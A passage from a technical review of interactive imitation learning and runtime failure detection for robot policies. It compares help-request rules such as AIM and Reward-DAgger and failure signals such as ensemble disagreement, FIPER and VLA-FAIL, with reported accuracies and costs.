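In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticise both the fixed threshold and the reliance on variance. In one of their driving examples, the car ahead turned suddenly and the variance gave no warning. In another, the variance triggered a request for help although the learner was driving well.

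The AIM method trains a network to predict when a person would intervene. The network learns to score the demonstrator's actions −1 and the learner's actions +1 when they differ clearly from the demonstrator's. It also learns to raise the score when a mistake is likely to follow soon. The learner requests help when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores in the states it has visited.

Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator with a limit of 2,000 steps of help. AIM's learner completed 82% of test drives, EnsembleDAgger's 60% and ThriftyDAgger's 58%. The demonstrator completed 84%. The percentile again did not limit how long takeovers lasted, and the demonstrator controlled 24% of AIM's steps in training. The demonstrators were neural networks, so the study did not measure the effect on people.

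Training several copies of a large robot model is expensive. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by using a separate, general-purpose model to estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed. The robot calls for help if this estimate falls clearly and steadily over 75 steps, or shows no upward trend over 225 steps. Li and colleagues chose these settings on four simulated tasks and kept them for a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, a large pretrained model that follows instructions in ordinary language.

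Across four physical tasks, the robot's average success rate without help rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds of corrections. It reached 53% with ThriftyDAgger and 55% with Diff-DAgger, which measures the uncertainty of a single policy. Each rate comes from 80 runs, so chance could account for much of the difference between methods.

Li and colleagues also report the return on human effort:

success rate with help / (1 + share of runs with a takeover).

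The score is the success rate divided by one plus the takeover rate, so a robot that succeeds in 90% of runs and needs a takeover in 40% scores 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. Reward-DAgger had the highest score in 9 of 12 comparisons on the physical tasks. In these tests, a takeover counted as a success if a person judged that the robot could still recover, so nobody had to complete the rescue. The measure can also favor recklessness, since a robot that asks for help in every run and always succeeds scores 0.5, while one that never asks and fails in 40% of runs scores 0.6.

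The progress signal reacts only after something has gone wrong or stalled, so Li and colleagues consider the method less suitable for high-risk tasks and for failures that are hard to reverse.

### What the cutoffs mean, and which methods have a proof

| Method | Quantity compared with the cutoff | How the designer sets the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | predicted difference from the demonstrator | by hand |
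| EnsembleDAgger | actual difference, and variance | by hand |
| HG-DAgger | variance, after training only | from doubt at human takeovers |
| ThriftyDAgger | variance, and estimated risk of failure | from a target rate of requests |
| CubeDAgger | distance of members from the demonstrator | by hand, then trains the ensemble to fit |
| AIM | predicted need for intervention | from a target rate of requests |
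| Reward-DAgger | recent trend in progress | once, on simulated tasks |

A fixed cutoff and a percentile respond differently when conditions change. If the learner masters a task and its uncertainty scores fall, a fixed cutoff triggers fewer takeovers, while a percentile recomputed on recent scores would still select the top 1%, even if every state were safe. If the robot moves to a place where half of the states are dangerous, a fixed cutoff could trigger help in all of the dangerous ones. A percentile would do so at first, but after enough updates it would again select only about 1% of states. Using a percentile therefore keeps the operator's workload predictable, but the level of protection varies.

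The budget cutoffs resemble conformal calibration but lack its guarantee, because every retraining changes the states the learner visits. None of these studies proves a limit on false alarms, missed dangers or accidents during training.

DAgger's regret theorem is the only full proof among these methods, and it does not automatically apply to the others. It assumes that the demonstrator's share of control fades, so that the training states become the ones the learner reaches alone, and that all of those states are labelled. EnsembleDAgger records a label at every step, so it could meet these conditions if takeovers become rare. SafeDAgger, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger train only on states where the demonstrator is in control, so the learner may never get corrections for mistakes that don't trigger a takeover.

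Cai and colleagues cite an earlier guarantee for an ideal rule that gives the demonstrator control whenever the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's by more than a small amount. AIM has to predict that difference before the demonstrator's action is available, and nobody has bounded how often its prediction is wrong.

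## How well disagreement detects failures on robots, compared with other signals

Robot policies often run with nobody watching, so they need an automatic way to detect when a run is going wrong. Ensemble disagreement is one possible signal. Others measure how unusual the camera images are, how widely a single policy's sampled actions spread, or whether its plans keep changing. To compare signals, researchers record complete runs, label each one a success or a failure, and check which runs would have set off an alarm.

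Many studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs in which the detector raises an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it doesn't. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 50%, as does one that never raises an alarm. Detecting unfamiliar situations does not guarantee a high score, because a robot may succeed with a towel of a new colour and drop one it has seen many times.

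### Detectors that learn from successful runs

Robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector built from successful runs alone. It computes a single score at each moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cutoff.

The cutoff changes over the course of a run. Suppose normal scores reach 0.2 while an arm approaches an object and 0.8 while it grips. A constant cutoff would have to be near 0.8 to avoid false alarms during the grip, so it would miss an unusual score of 0.6 during the approach. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets the cutoff for each point in the run and limits false alarms in familiar conditions. But in a slow run, the cutoff may not match what the robot is doing, so some later detectors use a constant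 one.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures. Six come from networks trained on successful runs, and the other three measure the smoothness of the motion, the distance to clusters of known observations, and the consistency of successive plans. Their own score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into standard bell-curve noise. The score is the squared distance between the network's output and the centre of the curve, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

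The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a square part on a peg, and two tasks for a real two-armed robot: folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the simulated camera by 10 cm during a run, crumpled the real towel and put a spatula beside it, or used a green towel when training had included only white and grey ones.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot when the best score was used for each task. The most consistent score was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated accuracy comparisons. The plan-consistency score, STAC, samples 256 plans at every step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and its alarm usually came after an average successful run would have ended.

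Many of the alarms coincided with a visible mishap, such as the part slipping out of the gripper, so they could stop the robot but not prevent the mishap. On the real robot, cutoffs calibrated in familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run in unfamiliar ones, including the successes. Recalibrating for each new setting helped, but requires successful runs from that setting.

Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of the comparison because they require a lot of computation and because random network distillation, one of the nine scores, had outperformed them in earlier work.

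### When members differ although nothing is wrong

Another, more basic objection to ensembles is that variance can be high when every action is valid, as in the earlier example of passing an obstacle on either side. If four of eight policies steer −0.4 and four steer 0.4, the variance is 0.16. If instead none of the policies has learned what to do, and their commands spread evenly from −0.35 to 0.35, the variance is only about 0.05. Some of those policies steer straight at the obstacle, yet the safe case would be ranked as more dangerous because its variance is higher.

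In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) tested two methods that use ensemble variance, ThriftyDAgger and PATO, on a robot arm. They saw many false alarms when the gripper was grasping or releasing an object, which they attribute to variety in the original demonstrations. For example, people probably close the gripper at slightly different moments, so the ensemble members disagree about when to do it.

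The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but it does measure how well the alarms matched the judgement of a person who watched each run and intervened when it looked unsafe. The overlap is the number of steps that both the person and the detector flagged, divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. If a person flags 20 steps and a detector flags 40, with 10 in common, the overlap is 10/50, or 0.2.

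| Task | Liu and colleagues' method | ThriftyDAgger | PATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 0.279 | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Threading (simulated) | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.101 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.120 |

These numbers don't isolate the fault, because missed dangers also reduce the overlap and neither competing method relied on ensemble variance alone. The best-performing method also had the advantage of learning from earlier human interventions, which required a full round of human supervision. It predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and raises an alarm if they lie far from the demonstrations or resemble the moments just before a person stepped in. Only one person took part per task.

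The better alarms seemed to help. After three rounds of training with the same number of interventions, the robot and its helper packed coffee pods successfully 92.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for ThriftyDAgger. On threading, the rates were 98.7% and 77.5%.

### Entropy and novelty together

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* replaces variance with entropy in a detector called FIPER. Entropy depends on how many distinct options the actions are spread over, not on how far apart the options are. In the obstacle example, if the steering range is divided into bins 0.1 wide, the safe commands fill two bins equally, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The confused commands fill eight bins equally, which gives 3 bits, so entropy correctly scores the confused case higher.

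FIPER needs only a single policy for this, not an ensemble. It samples a batch of plans from the policy, computes the entropy of the planned gripper positions at each future step, and adds up the entropies.

FIPER's other score measures novelty through random network distillation, which uses two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network does this well for observations like the ones it trained on and badly for others, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is.

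Either score alone can cause false alarms, because a policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, and its entropy may rise briefly in a run that succeeds. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only if both scores, summed over recent steps, exceed their cutoffs. Across three simulated and two real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 74% for entropy alone, 67% for novelty alone and 69% for logpZO. It detected failures after 30% of the maximum run length, on average.

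FIPER, which raises an alarm only when both scores cross their cutoffs, caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With the same type of cutoff, alarming on either score caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

The paper's false-alarm guarantee does not cover the cutoff used for these results. A version with the guarantee had the same balanced accuracy and lowered false alarms to 16%, but it caught only 72% of failures and caught them later, 47% of the way through. The researchers also chose each method's window length and cutoff type by its results on the same five tasks, so all of the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The comparison again did not include an ensemble.

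### A direct test on large robot models

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested ensembles of these models against the newer signals in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (June 2026).

Many of these models generate a plan by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed of the next change. Römer and colleagues compare the velocities of two members instead of their finished actions. They prove, for ideal velocities, that

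KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ (s/(1 − s)) × E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds,

where p₁ and p₂ are the members' distributions over plans, u₁ and u₂ are their velocities, and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished plan. E is an average over the partly formed plans of member 1. In practice, ten steps approximate the integral.

This measure avoids the obstacle problem in principle. If both members have learned to go left half the time and right half the time, their velocities match and the disagreement is zero. The measure also worked better in a test on ten long household tasks. For one model, SmolVLA, the rank correlation between low disagreement and success was 0.71, compared with 0.50 when disagreement was the distance between actions the members sampled independently.

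The failure-detection experiments used an ensemble of two members and three sets of tasks: pushing a T-shaped block in simulation, simulated household tasks with altered scenes, and real-world tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. The ensemble's balanced accuracy averaged 72%, eight percentage points above that of logpZO, the next-best method. Its advantage was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms when something was unfamiliar but harmless. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation.

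So a good measure of disagreement can detect failures better than the signals that earlier studies preferred to ensembles. But its accuracy averaged 72% across successes and failures, and it raised no alarm on 81% of successes, which implies that it detected only about 63% of failures.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, question how much the ensemble detects beyond which tasks the demonstrations covered. When they repeated the ten-task test, the ensemble gave a correlation of 0.75, while counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82.

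They then tested how well disagreement at the start predicted failure within each task. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a failed case gets a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.55, partly because 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred among repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score for that scene could predict. When they altered instructions, images and positions, the ensemble's AUROC rose to 0.75.

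Their alternative needs only one policy. It compares the network's internal representation of a scene with those of the demonstrations, and gives a score near 0 when some demonstrations are close and near 1 when none are. The better of two versions reached 0.61 within ordinary tasks and 0.79 with the alterations.

### Members that share an error

An ensemble can also fail when its members agree on a wrong action. This is more likely with large robot models, because developers rarely have the resources to pretrain several. Römer and colleagues instead fine-tune one pretrained model several times on the same data in different orders, so every member starts with any mistakes from pretraining.

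Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use ensemble members that are even more alike. They make four copies of π0.5, the robot model from the Reward-DAgger trials, with small random changes to some of the weights. Across 6,000 simulated runs with altered scenes, disagreement among the original and its four copies had the best average balanced accuracy, 76%. The entropy score and the variance of sampled actions each reached 71%, and random network distillation reached 63%.

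Disagreement did worse than its average in one set of tests with moved objects, where the robot failed 79% of the time but disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.64. Lee and Har note that such models sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat a memorised movement. Slightly altered copies could easily repeat the same movement, so they would agree even when the movement is wrong.

Keller and colleagues also found changes that were hard to detect from disagreement in their two-policy ensemble. Some changes to the scene cut success by about 40 percentage points. Yet when the target was moved or turned, or another object was placed beside it, disagreement distinguished the changed scenes from normal ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.69. When "do not" was added to the instruction partway through a run, the AUROC was 0.63, while a score based only on the instruction detected the change every time.

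A missed failure is only indirect evidence that the members shared an error, because they may have agreed on a reasonable action before the object slipped. To measure shared errors, researchers would have to count the missed failures in which all the members had proposed the same wrong action, and none of these studies reports that count. The closest evidence is still from the racing game, where the variance among five policies often stayed low after the car had left the track.

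### Computing cost, and cheaper signals

Every extra member needs training, takes up memory and delays each decision. Römer and colleagues measured the trade-off on their real tasks:

| Source of disagreement | Balanced accuracy | Added delay per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four members | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two members | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two members, cheapest settings | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a randomly altered copy | 68% | 29 ms |

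Going from two ensemble members to four added five points but nearly tripled the delay. Lee and Har gained even less from a larger ensemble, raising their average AUROC from 0.852 with two versions of the policy to 0.866 with five.

Training an ensemble can take more compute than running it. Keller and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours to train a second SmolVLA, a small model by current standards, and another 35 minutes each time they updated it. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 38.8 GPU-minutes with the ensemble and 0.8 with the faster version of their single-policy score.

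Altered copies avoid the extra training, but the size of their random changes has to be tuned. Lee and Har chose the size that best separated successes from failures, so the method uses some failed runs. The best size was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm, where 0.3 was worse than chance. In the final test on that arm, the robot had to put a black cup in a box after training with a green one. Random network distillation reached 91% and the altered copies 82.5%. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better guide to failure when a robot has only one narrow task.

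*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals that add only 1–2% to the time per decision. The first measures how far the network's last-layer activity is from its usual activity on the training data. The second compares successive plans. If a robot plans ten movements and carries out five before it plans again, the five unused movements should resemble the start of the new plan. Large, persistent differences suggest that the policy keeps switching between courses of action.

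VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal is high, the opposite of FIPER's rule. This catches more kinds of failure but lets the weaker signal add false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a real kitchen task with π0.5, the plan comparison scored 0.99 alone, while the combination scored 0.74. Across six real tasks and two models, though, the combination was more reliable. It can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its activity nor its plans look unusual. An ensemble whose members all behave this way would miss the failure too, though the study did not test an ensemble.

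### From test runs to regular use

All of these results come from simulations and laboratory robots, and none of the studies reports on a system in regular use. Failures were common in the tests but should be rare in a product, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of its runs, and its detector catches 63% of failures and raises no alarm in 81% of successful runs, as the two-member ensemble did. In 1,000 runs it would catch about 13 of 20 failures and raise 186 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. Familiar surroundings should reduce the false alarms, but nobody has shown by how much.

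The figures in the table are balanced accuracy unless labeled otherwise, and are averaged across tasks where a study covered several. The tasks and policies differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the signals.

| Signal | What it detects | Known failure | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of an ensemble's actions | Members propose different actions | False alarms when several actions are valid; silence when members share an error | Overlap of 0.12 with human interventions, with a risk score added |
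| Disagreement between members' velocities | Members have learned different distributions over plans | Shared errors; training and delay | 72% over simulated and real tasks; 78% on real tasks with four members |
| Disagreement among altered copies | Plans that depend on small changes to the weights | Some moved objects; needs tuning on failed runs | 76% in simulation; 82.5% on one real task |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar observations | False alarms in harmless new scenes | 67% over five tasks; 91% on one real task |
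| logpZO | Observations that are improbable given successful runs | False alarms in harmless new scenes | 69% over five tasks |
| Entropy of sampled actions | A policy with no clear set of options | Brief hesitation in successful runs | 74% over five tasks |
| FIPER | Novelty and high entropy together | Failures that show only one of the two | 78% over five tasks |
| Distance from the demonstrations inside one policy | Scenes the demonstrations did not cover | Harmless novelty; differences the network does not represent | AUROC of 0.79 with altered inputs |
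| VLA-FAIL | Unusual network activity or changing plans | Confident, consistent mistakes | Precision–recall area of 0.94 for one model in simulation |
| Imagined futures and past interventions | States far from the demonstrations or like those where people stepped in | Needs a round of full human supervision | Overlap of 0.26 with human interventions |
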